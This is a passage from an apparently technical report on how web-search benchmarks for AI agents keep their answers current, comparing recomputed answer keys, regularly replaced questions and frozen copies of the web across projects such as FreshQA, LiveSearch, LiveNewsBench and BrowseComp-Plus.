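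Few people do this work. The FreshQA readme thanks five helpers for updating questions and answers, and Vu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that support from the open-source community could help keep answers current between updates. Tu Vu, the first author of FreshQA, is also an author of SealQA, and the VT LLMs page lists two team members. Yet more people now rely on the answers, and Pham and colleagues name Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi among SealQA's users. If the maintainers of either set moved on to other work, its questions would still be online and easy to run, but its answer key would start to go out of date like GAIA's, and faster, because they chose so many questions whose answers change.

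## Keeping the questions and recomputing the answers by program

FreshQA's maintainers have to open a page and read it every time they check an answer. For many changing facts, a program can look up the answer instead. If a database records who coaches each football team, a benchmark's maintainers can store a query with the question and run it whenever they need the current coach's name. They don't have to follow the news to learn that a coach has changed, and running thousands of queries takes little more human effort than running one.

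### From Wikidata to share prices

*PAT-Questions* (Meem, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) contains 6,172 questions whose answers depend on the present, such as "Which team does Cristiano Ronaldo play for currently?" A program recomputes the answers from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, where a footballer's entry lists his teams with start and end dates. For his current team, the query selects one with a start date and either no end date or a future end date. For his previous team, it selects the one with the most recent past end date.

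About half of the questions need two steps. To answer "Who is the spouse of the current head of the state of Indonesia?", the program has to find the head of state and then that person's spouse. The stored answer for December 2023 is Iriana, the wife of Joko Widodo. Prabowo Subianto, who was divorced, replaced Widodo in October 2024. The program will keep returning Iriana if it repeats only the second step, but should find nobody if it repeats both. When they built the set, Meem and colleagues removed questions that had no answer, but an update can leave other questions without one. A human maintainer could have changed the answer to say that the president was unmarried.

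Meem and colleagues promised to rerun the queries every three months, because they expected most of the facts to change at most once every six months. Users can also rerun them at any time. The main weakness they acknowledge is that Wikidata may be slow to update. Writing questions from templates also produces some odd ones. One asks for the chief executive of Ken Murphy's current employer, and the answer is Murphy himself, who runs Tesco.

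Updating the answers made little difference to the scores. Given search results from January 2024, GPT-3.5 scored 15.5% on single-step questions against the December 2023 answer key and 14.8% against the December 2021 key. On two-step questions, it scored 7.6% against the newer key and 7.9% against the older one. Some answers hadn't changed in two years, and the model failed most of the questions anyway. An outdated key would lower a current agent's score more, because more of the agent's correct answers would be marked wrong.

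Flight prices and the weather change too quickly for quarterly updates to keep the answers correct. In *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of tasks that use live online services, 48 of the 84 marking programs fetch the correct answer when they mark a reply. These programs don't need a stored answer, but a flight's price can change between the agent's search and the marking. Luo and colleagues decided against using a language model as judge partly because its knowledge would be out of date. That objection is weaker if a program gives the judge the current answer.

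*FinSearchComp* (Hu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model judge with freshly fetched answers. It contains 635 financial questions, released in September 2025. For 244 of them, code fetches the answer from a data provider. The other 391 are about the past and have fixed answers. The project page, *FinSearchComp Benchmark*, lists the answer to "IBM latest close price" as "Will change".

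Hu, Jiao and colleagues mark these replies after the relevant market has closed, so a share price can't move between the reply and the marking. For exchange rates, they accept any value within the day's range, plus a small margin. They also tell the judge to check only the numbers, not the dates. The judge's instructions include a made-up example in which a gold price from the previous evening passes because it is within 60 cents of the current one. An agent can therefore get credit for an outdated price if the market has barely moved.

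The judge was also less reliable on the changing questions, agreeing with human markers on about 91.5% of replies, compared with at least 95.5% for the questions with fixed answers. But recomputing the answers prevented models from answering from memory. With search turned off, all but one of the models scored zero on the changing questions, and the exception correctly answered 2.2% of those about Greater China.

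The scores also depended heavily on access to data. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 37.3% on the changing questions through its own website and 69.2% on a platform that gave it a financial data plugin. The questions about the past are easier for other researchers to reuse because the download includes the answers. *Mint-Agent* (2026), which introduces a set of finance models, describes how it marked replies to those questions.

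### How LiveSearch works

In LiveSearch, which appeared in October 2026, Wang and colleagues store every question with a program. Each question has three parts:

- The text, which never changes.
- A program that requests data from a financial data service and extracts one value. It specifies which row to use, such as the latest trading day, which field to read and how to round the result.
- A matching rule that sets how closely a reply has to agree with that value. The usual rule allows small numerical differences but rejects any reply with the wrong sign.

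The programs contain no branches or free-form calculations, so the same data always produces the same answer.

Wang and colleagues begin with the data and then write the questions. Their software collects responses from the service and lists the values that a program could extract. A language model picks the values worth asking about and writes the questions, but it can't choose the answers. This produced 3,320 questions, and they selected 153 for daily use, covering companies and funds from obscure to well known.

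A question may refer to time only in relative terms, such as "the most recent trading day", and an automatic check rejects any question that contains a date. GAIA uses dates to keep answers fixed, whereas Wang and colleagues want the answers to change so that memorised ones become useless.

Every day, a scheduled job updates the answer key without help from people or a language model:

1. It sets the date range in each program to suit the day of the test.
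2. It runs all the programs.
3. It saves the answers in a dated snapshot, together with the unrounded values, the dates they refer to and the exact requests.
4. It leaves out any question for which the service has no data that day, but keeps the question for later.

The scoring program then checks that the snapshot has an answer for every question in that day's set. If one is missing or marked as an error, the whole run fails. Falling back on the previous day's answer could let a stale answer go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues also never request old figures again to score a past run, since the service may have revised them.

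Because the questions stay the same, researchers can follow how each answer changes over time. They can't do this with LiveSearchBench or EvoBrowseComp, which stay current by generating new questions.

### One share over three days

One LiveSearch question concerns the latest change in the price of a Hong Kong share with the code 01022. The price is "back-adjusted", which means that the provider has restated it to allow for events such as dividends and share splits. Wang and colleagues ran the same program on three consecutive days in September 2026:

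| Snapshot | Price change from the service (HK$) | Reference answer | Would the answer from 14 September pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September | −0.01 | −0.01 | Yes |
| 15 September | 0.005 | 0.01 | No |
| 16 September | −0.005 | −0.01 | Yes |

An agent that copied the first day's answer would have been right on the first day, wrong on the second, and right on the third. It would have passed on the third day only because of rounding, since the fall that day was half as large as on the first.

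Rounding can also hide a change. The opening price of another Hong Kong share, 00361, fell from HK$0.039 to HK$0.038, but the reference answer was 0.04 on all three days. The number of answers that change therefore depends partly on how many decimal places the benchmark uses.

### How quickly the answers changed

Wang and colleagues had answers to 109 questions on all three days, and 76 of those answers (70%) changed at least once. Sixty-seven changed between the first two days and 69 between the last two.

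They also tested submitting the previous day's answer key. It failed on 66 questions the first time and 68 the second, so most of a leaked key would be out of date within a day. It would still score 39% or 38% without any research. The first day's answers failed on 71 questions by the third day, only five more than on the second day, so many of the remaining answers probably change slowly enough for a leaked copy to stay useful for much longer.

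Of the answers from 14 September, 34 passed against both later snapshots, 62 failed against both, and nine failed only on 16 September. The remaining four, including the one about share 01022, failed on 15 September and passed the next day. In the other three cases, the unrounded figure had also returned to its original value.

The 70% figure doesn't estimate how quickly financial answers change in general, because Wang and colleagues chose the questions from those whose answers they expected to change daily. Three sources of daily trading records supplied 76 of the 109 questions (coincidentally also the number of answers that changed), and the answers to 67 of those 76 changed. The answers about interest rates hardly changed.

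In the main test, Wang and colleagues gave six models general web search but no access to the financial data service. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest, at 76.7%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 76.2%. Step 5 Preview and GPT-6 Astra both scored 74.5%, GLM-5.3 scored 73.3% and Kimi K3 scored 70.9%. With about 110 questions, the usual size of a day's set, each score would have a standard error of around four percentage points, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is best.

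The scores also don't measure how often these models get ordinary financial questions right. Before choosing the daily set, Wang and colleagues removed the types of question that all five models in an earlier test had answered correctly. This makes the set better for distinguishing between models, but also harder than a random selection.

### The same 85 questions two days apart

Wang and colleagues also compared three models on the same 85 questions on 14 and 16 September, using the correct answers for each day. They left out 15 September because the tool that opens web pages wasn't working.

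| Model | Correct on 14 September | Correct on 16 September | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57 | 57 | 11 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | 57 | 11 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 59 | 57 | 12 | 10 |

DeepSeek's score was the same on both dates, but its results changed on 22 of the 85 questions. Changes in the correct answers don't explain all of these differences, because DeepSeek fell from 21 correct to 15 on the 29 questions whose answers stayed the same. Kimi lost three correct results on these 29 questions and GLM lost five, and none of the three models gained any. On the 56 questions whose answers had changed, DeepSeek improved from 36 correct to 42.

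A changed answer key can't explain those losses. The agents may have searched differently, the search tool may have returned different pages, or the judge may have made mistakes. If these differences were random, some results would probably have improved, so the models may have shared a problem, such as continuing trouble with the web tools. This inference is uncertain because the models may have failed on many of the same questions.

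Wang and colleagues had only one run per model on each date, and they present the comparison as descriptive, not explanatory. Running each agent several times on the same day would show how much its results vary when neither the question nor the answer has changed. Without that baseline, a change between two dates is weak evidence that an agent is getting better or worse at finding current facts.

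### What counts as the latest figure

A program can't look up the "latest" figure until someone defines "latest", so Wang and colleagues distinguish between the day of the test, the last day of data requested (the request cutoff), and the date of the figure returned (the observed period).

These dates can differ even for a simple question about how many shares were traded. For the Hong Kong stock 08033, the answer was 372,000 on 14 September and 50,000 on the next two days. The request cutoff for the last snapshot was 16 September, but the figure was still from the 15th. A maintainer who saw only the repeated answer might think the update had failed.

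Across the three days, 33 of the 109 answers stayed the same. For 16 of these, the service had no newer figure. For the other 17, the newer figure matched the old one, at least after rounding. The observed period lets a reviewer tell these cases apart.

Besides choosing the wrong day for thinly traded shares, agents often used the wrong definition or source, even after several searches. To find the value of US shares traded in a day, some multiplied the number of shares by the closing price instead of looking up the reported value. The result can be noticeably wrong because most of the trades took place at other prices. Others took the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds from a data aggregator, which gave 1.247%, but the official figure was 1.2439%.

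It's less clear that agents were wrong about back-adjusted prices. Financial websites calculate these differently, and the reference answer follows one provider's method. Hu, Jiao and colleagues excluded adjusted prices from FinSearchComp for this reason. Unless a LiveSearch question states the method, an agent may give a reasonable answer and still be marked wrong.

This could make a perfect score impossible. In a pilot test of 86 questions, there were ten that none of the 11 models answered correctly. Some of these may just be difficult, but others may require a figure that no public page calculates the way the data service does. Giving the agents access to the service would help to distinguish these cases, but Wang and colleagues leave that test for later work.

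### Where recomputing the answers falls short

The financial data service behind LiveSearch is proprietary, so outside researchers can't freely rerun the programs. Wang and colleagues offer saved snapshots, descriptions of the data requests and controlled access to the evaluation, but anyone who wants to test an agent on the questions today still depends on them for up-to-date answers. Several of them work at StepFun, which makes one of the six models they tested, so independent checks would be particularly useful.

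Anyone can rerun the queries in PAT-Questions, but the answers are only as current as Wikidata. *TimeSage-EV* (2026), a benchmark for analysing data that changes over time, requires publicly accessible sources, and most of its answers have to update at least monthly. The public sources make the answers easier for outsiders to check, but a copied answer may stay correct for weeks.

LiveSearch is also narrow. In the set used to study changing answers, every question is in Chinese and needs only one data request. The questions cover shares, funds, market indices and economic figures, but not currencies, commodities or derivatives. An agent could do well on them and still struggle to combine figures from several companies. Wang and colleagues argue that the method would work in any field with a stable source of structured data. That seems plausible for sports results or software releases, but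 someone would have to decide what "latest" means in each field.

The judge is another source of error. Wang and colleagues use Gemini 3.5 Flash and give it the name of the matching rule but not the numerical tolerance, so it has to set its own. If it made mistakes as often as FinSearchComp's judge did on changing questions, more than 8% of its verdicts would be wrong, while the best and worst of the six models are only 5.8 percentage points apart. Since 106 of the 109 reference answers are numbers, a simple program could do most of the marking if agents had to reply in a fixed format, as they do in GAIA.

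Many facts that people look up aren't in a database. A database may record that a company has a new chief executive, but probably not whether the previous one was forced out. Even when the fact is there, the program will copy any mistake in the data, and an agent that finds the correct answer elsewhere will be marked wrong. A person checking several sources might notice the conflict, but nobody reviews LiveSearch's answers during the daily update.

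A program also can't easily handle a question that no longer makes sense. If a company is bought and its shares stop trading, the data service may have no new price to return, and LiveSearch would leave the question out of that day's set. An agent that kept quoting the last price as if the shares were still trading would not lose a point, although users would want a test to catch that mistake.

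## Replacing old questions with new ones

A benchmark with an up-to-date answer key can still fail to test web search, because a model may have learned the current answers in training. Some benchmark builders conclude that they have to replace the questions as well as the answers. If each new batch of questions concerns events after the models' training data ends, an agent should have to search to answer correctly.

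Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to replace old questions with new ones in *RealTime QA*. Every Saturday they posted about 30 multiple-choice questions from the weekly news quizzes of CNN, The Week and USA Today, and they accepted answers until the next set appeared. One question in June 2022 asked which age group in the US had started to receive Covid-19 vaccinations "this week" (children under five). Over the first year, when GPT-3 had to write the answer itself, it got 34.6% exactly right with Google results and 15.3% from memory. About 12% of the questions didn't need recent information. For example, after Microsoft retired Internet Explorer, one asked when the browser had first appeared.

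These questions went out of date quickly. Kasai and colleagues found that GPT-3's scores held up for about 24 hours after a set of questions was released and then fell substantially. A phrase like "this week" means something different by the following Saturday, so an agent tested late may find the wrong event.

### How LiveNewsBench makes its questions

Yunfan Zhang, Kathleen McKeown and Smaranda Muresan released *LiveNewsBench* in February 2026. Its questions name the event or date they refer to, and software does most of the work:

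1. It takes major events from Wikipedia's archive of current events, and GPT-4.1 turns each summary into a search query.
2. It looks for articles from about 100 approved news outlets, published between three days before the event and eleven days after. GPT-4.1 removes irrelevant articles, which leaves about five per event.
3. GPT-5.1 reads the articles, drafts several questions and picks the best. The answer has to be a short fact that requires more than one article, depends on news from 2025 or later, and is unlikely to change.
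4. GPT-5.1 answers the question again from the same articles. If the two answers differ, the software discards the question.
5. GPT-5.1 checks the remaining questions against a reworded version of the rules.

The instructions to GPT-5.1 include examples of good and bad questions. A good one asks for the total number of payloads on the two lunar landers that SpaceX launched on 15 January 2025 (the answer is 16). A bad one asks how many aid trucks would enter Gaza in 42 days at 600 a day. It is bad because a model can work out the answer from the question alone, and because the ceasefire terms might change.

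Since the same model writes, answers and checks the questions, a misreading that it makes consistently will pass the check. Zhang and colleagues used one model for all three steps because other models often failed to work out the answers, so using them as checkers would have removed many of the hardest questions. One of the three researchers then reviewed questions by hand, rejecting about 15%, until 200 had passed. A researcher from outside the project independently checked 100 of them and agreed with the first reviewer on 92%. OpenAI's search product later answered 90% of the 200 correctly, so probably no more than about a tenth of the reference answers are wrong.

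The first release has more than 1,100 questions and cost about $700 to make. The test questions concern events from November and December 2025, and older questions are for developing and training search agents. Zhang and colleagues promise to renew the questions every quarter, and to keep renewing the human-checked part for at least two years if enough people use it.

### What models know without searching

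To find out how much models could answer from memory, Zhang and colleagues tested them without web access on the 200 checked questions, the latest version of FreshQA, and the 254 questions of SealQA-Hard. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | FreshQA, all | SealQA-Hard, all | FreshQA, fast-changing | SealQA-Hard, fast-changing | LiveNewsBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.2 | 31.9 | 47.4 | 28.1 | 21.5 |
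| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 26.8 | 34.4 | 21.9 | 14.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.8 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 10.9 | 14.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8 | 23.2 | 42.9 | 20.3 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no thinking | 55.3 | 27.6 | 35.7 | 20.3 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 61.0 | 31.5 | 40.9 | 20.3 | 10.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro got almost three quarters of FreshQA right without opening a web page. Much of that score comes from questions whose answers rarely or never change. FreshQA has 154 fast-changing questions, and judging from the percentages, Gemini got about 84% of the other 446 right. But it also got nearly half of the fast-changing ones right, more than twice its score on LiveNewsBench.

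The case against SealQA-Hard is weaker. Gemini scored about 11 points higher on its fast-changing subset than on LiveNewsBench, but the subset has only 64 questions, so the difference could be due to chance. Kimi also scored lower on the subset than on LiveNewsBench.

A low score from memory is useful only if agents can find the answers by searching, since impossible questions would also produce low scores. Agents could find most of the LiveNewsBench answers. With up to five searches and five page visits, DeepSeek V3.2 in thinking mode went from 10.0% to 84.5%, and Gemini went from 20.5% to 60.5%. Zhang and colleagues report no runs with search for FreshQA or SealQA, so their results don't show how much searching would have raised those scores. The FreshQA scores also depend on how recently its maintainers had checked the answer key.

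Models can sometimes guess the answer to a question about an event they have never read about. When asked which US agency had attacked a Venezuelan dock allegedly used by drug smugglers, several models correctly answered the CIA, apparently because of its history of covert operations abroad.

### Why updating the answers may not be enough

A model can do well from memory against a current answer key if most answers haven't changed since its training data ended. The half-life of the answers, *h*, is the number of months it takes for half of them to change. If a model's training data ends *a* months before the test, the share of answers that are still the same is 2^(−*a*/*h*). With a half-life of 24 months and a gap of eight months, this is 2^(−1/3), or about 79%. A refresh would correct the other 21%, but a model that had learned every answer in training could still score about 79% without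 searching.

This is an illustration, not an estimate for FreshQA, because no model knows every answer and answers change at different rates. Some FreshQA questions have answers that never change. If these made up a quarter of a set and the rest had a half-life of 24 months, about 85% of the answers would be unchanged, compared with 40% if every question had a half-life of six months.

The gap also shrinks whenever a developer releases a model with more recent training data, no matter how often the maintainers update the answer key. The objection is much weaker for LiveSearch, where a day-old key was wrong on about 60% of the questions.

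### Other sources of new questions

Memory can also affect scores when agents have web access. *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models on BrowseComp questions, giving them a fixed collection of documents with everything that supported the answers removed. On average, the models found the right answer within four attempts for 6.2% of the questions, compared with 26.1% when they answered from memory. In related tests, more than half of the agents' queries came from their own guesses rather than from anything they had read. The paper concludes that agents often search to confirm what they already believe. However, the collection still contained misleading documents, so some agents may have abandoned a correct guess because of what they read.

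LiveBrowseComp has 335 questions that each depend on a fact from the 90 days before the set was built. All 11 models scored below 2% from memory. With search, GLM 5.1 fell from 68.0% on BrowseComp to 33.9% on LiveBrowseComp, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell only from 51.4% to 37.6% and overtook it. Human searchers solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's, which suggests that the new ones aren't simply harder to research.

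*LiveSearchBench* (2025) compares two copies of Wikidata from different dates and writes questions about facts that were added or changed between them, such as which country would host the ICLR 2026 conference (Brazil). *EvoBrowseComp* uses agents that browse the live web, collect facts from 2026 and combine them into 800 long questions in English and Chinese.

| Question set | Source of questions | Renewal | Check for a single answer |
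|---|---|---|---|
| LiveNewsBench | News articles about the same event | Every quarter | GPT-5.1 answers again from the articles, and a person reviews 200 questions |
| EvoBrowseComp | Facts that agents find on the live web | Every year | Six models make three attempts each |
| LiveBrowseComp | Recent records of news, films, games, sport, earthquakes and software flaws | Archived versions, but people write every question | People check every answer proposed in 32 model attempts |
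| LiveSearchBench | Differences between two copies of Wikidata | Possible with any later pair of copies | A database query must return exactly one result |

The database query is the most exact of these checks, but it covers only what Wikidata contains. If a question asks which footballer played for three particular clubs, and two players did, the query will find only one of them if Wikidata is missing one of those clubs from the other's career.

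The check in EvoBrowseComp probably misses many questions that have a second valid answer. It removes a question if more than 80% of the 18 attempts agree on the same answer and it differs from the key, but models seldom agree on an answer to questions this hard. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested, got only 46.2% of the English questions right with web tools. When people reviewed 400 of the finished questions, 87.8% passed every check, so about one in eight had a fault in the evidence or the wording.

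LiveBrowseComp has a stricter rule. Four models attempt each question eight times with web search, and people check every answer the models propose against all the clues. They discard the question if any alternative answer fits. Reviewers also discard it if they find older pages that could replace the recent evidence. LiveBrowseComp acknowledges that this takes a lot of expert time, which makes the set expensive and hard to expand.

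Automation can also require a lot of computing. Making the 800 questions in EvoBrowseComp took about 40,000 hours of graphics processor time, or 50 hours per question. This is one reason for the yearly schedule, along with the shortage of suitable new facts.

*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) produces simpler questions cheaply. Its software turns the past day's news into about 2,000 multiple-choice questions for roughly $4, and anyone can run it at any time. Human reviewers found 92% of a sample clear and suitable. They rejected one question about when the boxer George Foreman was born, which a model doesn't need recent news to answer.

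### Comparing one edition with the next

If an agent scores 80% on the spring questions and 70% on the summer ones, it may have become worse at searching, or the summer questions may be harder. LiveSearchBench shows how large this problem can be. It includes 300 questions made from Wikidata changes in late 2021 and 300 made by the same method from changes in mid-2025. Answering from memory, the model Qwen2.5-14B scored 20.9% on the older batch and, as expected, less on the newer one, 7.0%. But even with retrieved passages added to its prompt, it scored 52.8% on the older batch and only 26.6% on the newer one.

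With retrieval, the gap between the two batches grew from 14 points to 26. It should have shrunk considerably if the batches differed only in what the model could remember. The newer facts may have been harder to find, particularly those about people and organisations with little online coverage. LiveSearchBench acknowledges that part of the gap may reflect accidental differences in difficulty.

By chance alone, an agent that scores around 75% could easily get results eight points apart on two editions of 200 equally hard questions. The choice of questions can also depend on the models available at the time. EvoBrowseComp drops any question that all six of its test models can answer, so an edition made with better models would probably be harder.

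These problems matter less when researchers test all the agents on the same edition at about the same time. Li and colleagues give each edition a unique signature that records the generating model, its settings and the date. This helps research groups check whether they used the same questions, but different editions can still vary in difficulty.

To track progress over several years, researchers could run an unchanged agent on every new edition and use its scores to estimate how the difficulty changes. But the agent's knowledge of the background to the news would become increasingly outdated, and the model's developer might withdraw it. Fixed sets like GAIA don't need this adjustment.

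### New events and changed facts

The questions in LiveNewsBench have answers that don't change, such as the number of payloads on a rocket launched in January 2025, so an agent doesn't have to decide whether a page is out of date. It could do well on the benchmark and still name the former mayor of Paris when asked for the current one. Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave out answers that may change because fixed answers are easier to mark. They are working on a separate extension to cover changing facts.

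LiveBrowseComp also excludes answers that might change within its 90-day window, such as box-office totals and league standings. LiveSearchBench comes closer to testing changed facts, because it includes cases in which Wikidata replaced one value with another. A model that remembers the old value will get such a question wrong. But the main results combine these cases with newly added facts, so they don't show how well agents handle changed facts.

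Rules against unstable answers don't always work, especially with breaking news. *You.com vs built-in web search* (August 2026), by Braintrust, which sells AI evaluation tools, tested four models on 1,329 LiveNewsBench questions. With search, the models got 88.1% of the sports questions right and 74.6% of those about disasters and accidents. Braintrust notes that the disaster questions often ask for casualty figures or damage estimates that changed as the story developed. An agent that reports the final death toll could be marked wrong if the question writer used an early article. The disaster questions were also the hardest to answer from memory, so outdated reference answers may explain only part of the difference.

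### How old editions age

Questions about recent events can become easier to answer without search as the events age. In Braintrust's test without search, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly answered 34% of the questions about December 2025 and 64% of those about May 2025. With search, its scores showed no similar trend, so searching added 53 points for events eight to nine months old but only 18 points for those 14 to 16 months old. Someone who used only the older questions could conclude that web search helps this model very little.

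The questions about May to September came from the part of the set intended for training, so a developer may have used them to train a model. If such training were the main explanation, scores should have dropped sharply for October, the first month after the training questions end. But GPT-5.6 Terra scored 52.6% for September and 52.0% for October. General knowledge of the events seems a more likely explanation, though the model could also have seen later questions online.

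LiveNewsBench's questions became easier to answer from memory within months. When the benchmark appeared, the best model could answer 21.5% of the checked questions about November and December 2025 that way. By August, GPT-5.6 Terra could answer about 42% of the questions from those two months. The comparison isn't exact, because Braintrust used more questions than the 200 the researchers had checked. But it suggests that replacing questions yearly may be too slow for major news, even if EvoBrowseComp's questions about obscure facts stay useful for longer.

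Questions can become outdated at different times for different models. GLM-5.2 answered only 2.8% of Braintrust's questions from memory, and it did hardly any better on those about older events. A single expiry date for an edition would therefore be too late for some models and unnecessarily early for others. Running each model with search off measures more directly how much an edition still tests.

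It isn't clear whether the quarterly renewals have happened. The most recent event in Braintrust's test was 236 days old, although two new editions should have appeared by then. Braintrust may have chosen an older edition, or no newer one may have been available.

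## Testing agents on a frozen copy of the web

With the methods described so far, agents still search the live web. Even with a perfect answer key, agents tested a year apart would search different pages and use search engines that had changed. Some researchers avoid this by storing a collection of pages, choosing questions that those pages answer, and having every agent search only the collection. If the pages date from January 2026 and give Anne Hidalgo as mayor of Paris, "Hidalgo" stays the correct answer for that collection even after Paris has a new mayor. Anyone can repeat the test a year later on the same pages.

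*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes live search services as "highly dynamic in content and consistently evolving over time". It also objects that a score from the live web measures the model and the search engine together. To separate the two, it tests the same models with different search tools over the same 100,195 pages. BM25, a method from the 1990s, matches the words in a query, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B compares meanings. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% and 35.4%. A commercial search engine probably changes much less in a year than these two tools differ, but many reported differences between models are also much smaller than these gaps in scores.

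### How DeepResearchGym works

*DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) argues that commercial search services' "continuous evolution undermines reproducibility and fair benchmarking", and offers two stored collections instead. One, ClueWeb22-B, has about 87 million English pages from 2022, mostly from heavily visited sites such as Wikipedia and major news outlets. The other, part of FineWeb, has over 180 million documents from a crawl in December 2024.

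Agents use the collections through two services:

- The search service takes a query and returns a ranked list of stored pages. A language model turns the query and each page into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the service looks for the pages closest to the query. Because the pages, the model and the index stay the same, so does the ranking.
- The page-fetch service takes a web address and returns the text that the crawler saved from it.

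The judge needs the page-fetch service to grade reports, just as the agent needs it to read pages. An agent's report cites ordinary web addresses, and the live pages may have changed or disappeared since the crawl. A judge that opened the live pages could reject a claim that the stored version supports. The service gives the judge the saved text, so it can check the report against what the agent read.

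Ning and colleagues tested agents on 1,000 questions from Bing's search logs, choosing those for which users had clicked on the most pages. The questions have no short reference answers. A language model extracts key points from the clicked pages, and the main score is the share of these points that a report covers. The clicked pages are in ClueWeb22, so most of the evidence should be in the collection, but researchers who use their own questions have to check this.

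### Making sure the pages contain the answer

Chen and colleagues started with the existing questions in BrowseComp and collected pages to fit them. BrowseComp includes answers but not the pages that support them, so the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find a supporting page for every clue. It produced nothing usable for 124 of the 1,266 questions, and they dropped another 137 because they couldn't download all the pages. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the evidence and looking for what was missing, which left 830 questions. To make the right pages harder to find, the researchers searched Google for parts of each question and added an average of 76 other pages per question.

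GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when given all the evidence for each one, and human reviewers confirmed that the pages also supported the answer key on the rest. This shows that the pages agree with the key, but the key could still be wrong, because o3 and the students were looking for pages that supported a given answer. They did catch some errors, such as a question that treated an author and an actor with the same name as one person. But if an answer had become outdated, they could still have found an old page that supported it.

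A collection built around its questions may also be too easy to search. Chen and colleagues checked this by adding over nine million general web pages, which made the collection almost 100 times larger. Qwen3-32B's score with the newer search tool fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. The researchers concluded that the size of the collection didn't affect how models and search tools compared, but they tested only two weak models, which searched fewer than twice per question on average.

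*CMASS* (2026) avoids the problem by using a collection of 553 million documents that other researchers assembled for a different purpose. It takes questions from existing sets, including BrowseComp-Plus, and requires the collection to support every condition needed to justify the answer. Researchers also still use the original BrowseComp-Plus pages. *CORE* (2026), which introduces a search method for agents, reports tests on all 830 of that benchmark's questions.

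*ScholarGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents find the papers relevant to a request in a frozen collection of 570,000 academic papers. Shen and colleagues took 2,536 requests from two earlier datasets in which experts had already listed the correct papers, and built the collection from the papers in those datasets. The search tool always returns the same results for the same query. Shen and colleagues report no comparison with live search.

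Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026) made a separate collection of pages for each of 100 report-writing tasks in *DR³-Eval*. Each collection comes in several versions, the largest of which has 466 pages on average. They selected the evidence first and then wrote a question that required it. Every version includes all the supporting pages, along with irrelevant pages and "distractors", which are outdated, one-sided or inaccurate. In a check of 20 tasks, agents did about as well with no pages as with a collection without the supporting pages, so the other pages gave them little help.

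### Stored pages behind a live search engine

Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) designed *Deep Research Bench* to avoid the "time decay" they saw in GAIA. Many of their tasks come from research for clients, and some have answers that change. One task is to find the total number of Class II medical device recalls by the US Food and Drug Administration, which rises with every new recall.

For each task, their software ran many related searches and saved the pages it found, typically between 10,000 and 111,000 depending on the type of task. When an agent searches, a system called RetroSearch does the following:

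1. It sends the query to a service that returns live Google results.
2. It looks for a stored copy of each page, using a public web archive as a backup, and removes any page without one.
3. It has a language model write a new preview of each remaining page from the stored text.
4. It returns the list in Google's usual format.

RetroSearch freezes the pages, but their ranking still comes from live Google results. If Google later ranks an old page below hundreds of newer ones, an agent may no longer find it, even though RetroSearch still has a copy. Two runs a year apart are therefore less comparable than they would be in DeepResearchGym. The live ranking can also reveal which pages became important after the copy was made. Bosse and colleagues assumed that this effect was minimal and left it for later study.

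*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, reports measuring this kind of leak in its search tool. The tool hides anything created after a set date, but it still slightly favoured papers and software packages that became prominent later, about as much as live search did. Four of the 600 search sessions audited returned content that was too new or impossible to date.

### Scores on live and frozen pages

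Three of the projects ran the same agents on live and stored pages. The table shows some of the results on a scale of 0 to 100. The three benchmarks measure different things, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Benchmark | Agent or model | Live web | Stored pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearchGym | GPT-Researcher | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| DeepResearchGym | OpenDeepSearch | 32.9 | 42.8 |
| DeepResearchGym | HuggingFace-DeepSearch | 33.0 | 35.2 |
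| Deep Research Bench | o3 | 51 | 46 |
| Deep Research Bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 48 | 39 |
| Deep Research Bench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45 | 46 |
| DR³-Eval | Qwen3-235B | 48.0 | 48.3 |
| DR³-Eval | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.8 | 57.1 |

In DeepResearchGym, most agents covered more key points when they used the stored pages. This may be because the key points came from pages in ClueWeb22. The agents' ranking hardly changed, but their results on individual questions did, especially on how well their citations supported their claims.

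Nine of the eleven models in Deep Research Bench did worse on the stored pages, and the average score across all eleven was about three points lower. Bosse and colleagues collected all the results within two months, so changes to the web probably explain little of the difference. Missing pages are a more likely cause, although with only two runs per task, some of the difference could be chance.

Overall scores in DR³-Eval barely differ between the stored collection and the live web because larger changes in the component scores cancel out. Qwen3-235B cited 36.3% of the required documents with the stored collection and 28.0% on the live web, while its score for following instructions was 5.6 points higher on the live web. Xie and colleagues call the citation results particularly consistent, but only Gemini's are. A lower citation score doesn't necessarily mean worse research, because an agent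 on the live web may find the same fact on a page that isn't on the required list.

### When the model knows more than the pages

A frozen copy of the web gets older while new models keep coming out. Suppose the stored pages date from January 2026 and the question is "Who is the mayor of Paris?" A model with a 2025 knowledge cutoff would answer Anne Hidalgo, which matches the pages. A model whose training data runs to September 2026 may have learned her successor's name, but every page it can find still lists Hidalgo as mayor. The judge marks this model correct if it answers from the pages and wrong if it allows for their age and names the successor, even though a user would want the successor's name.

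Adding "as of January 2026" to the question makes Hidalgo the only correct answer, so the newer model no longer loses a point for being up to date. But as with GAIA's dated questions, the model may be able to answer from memory.

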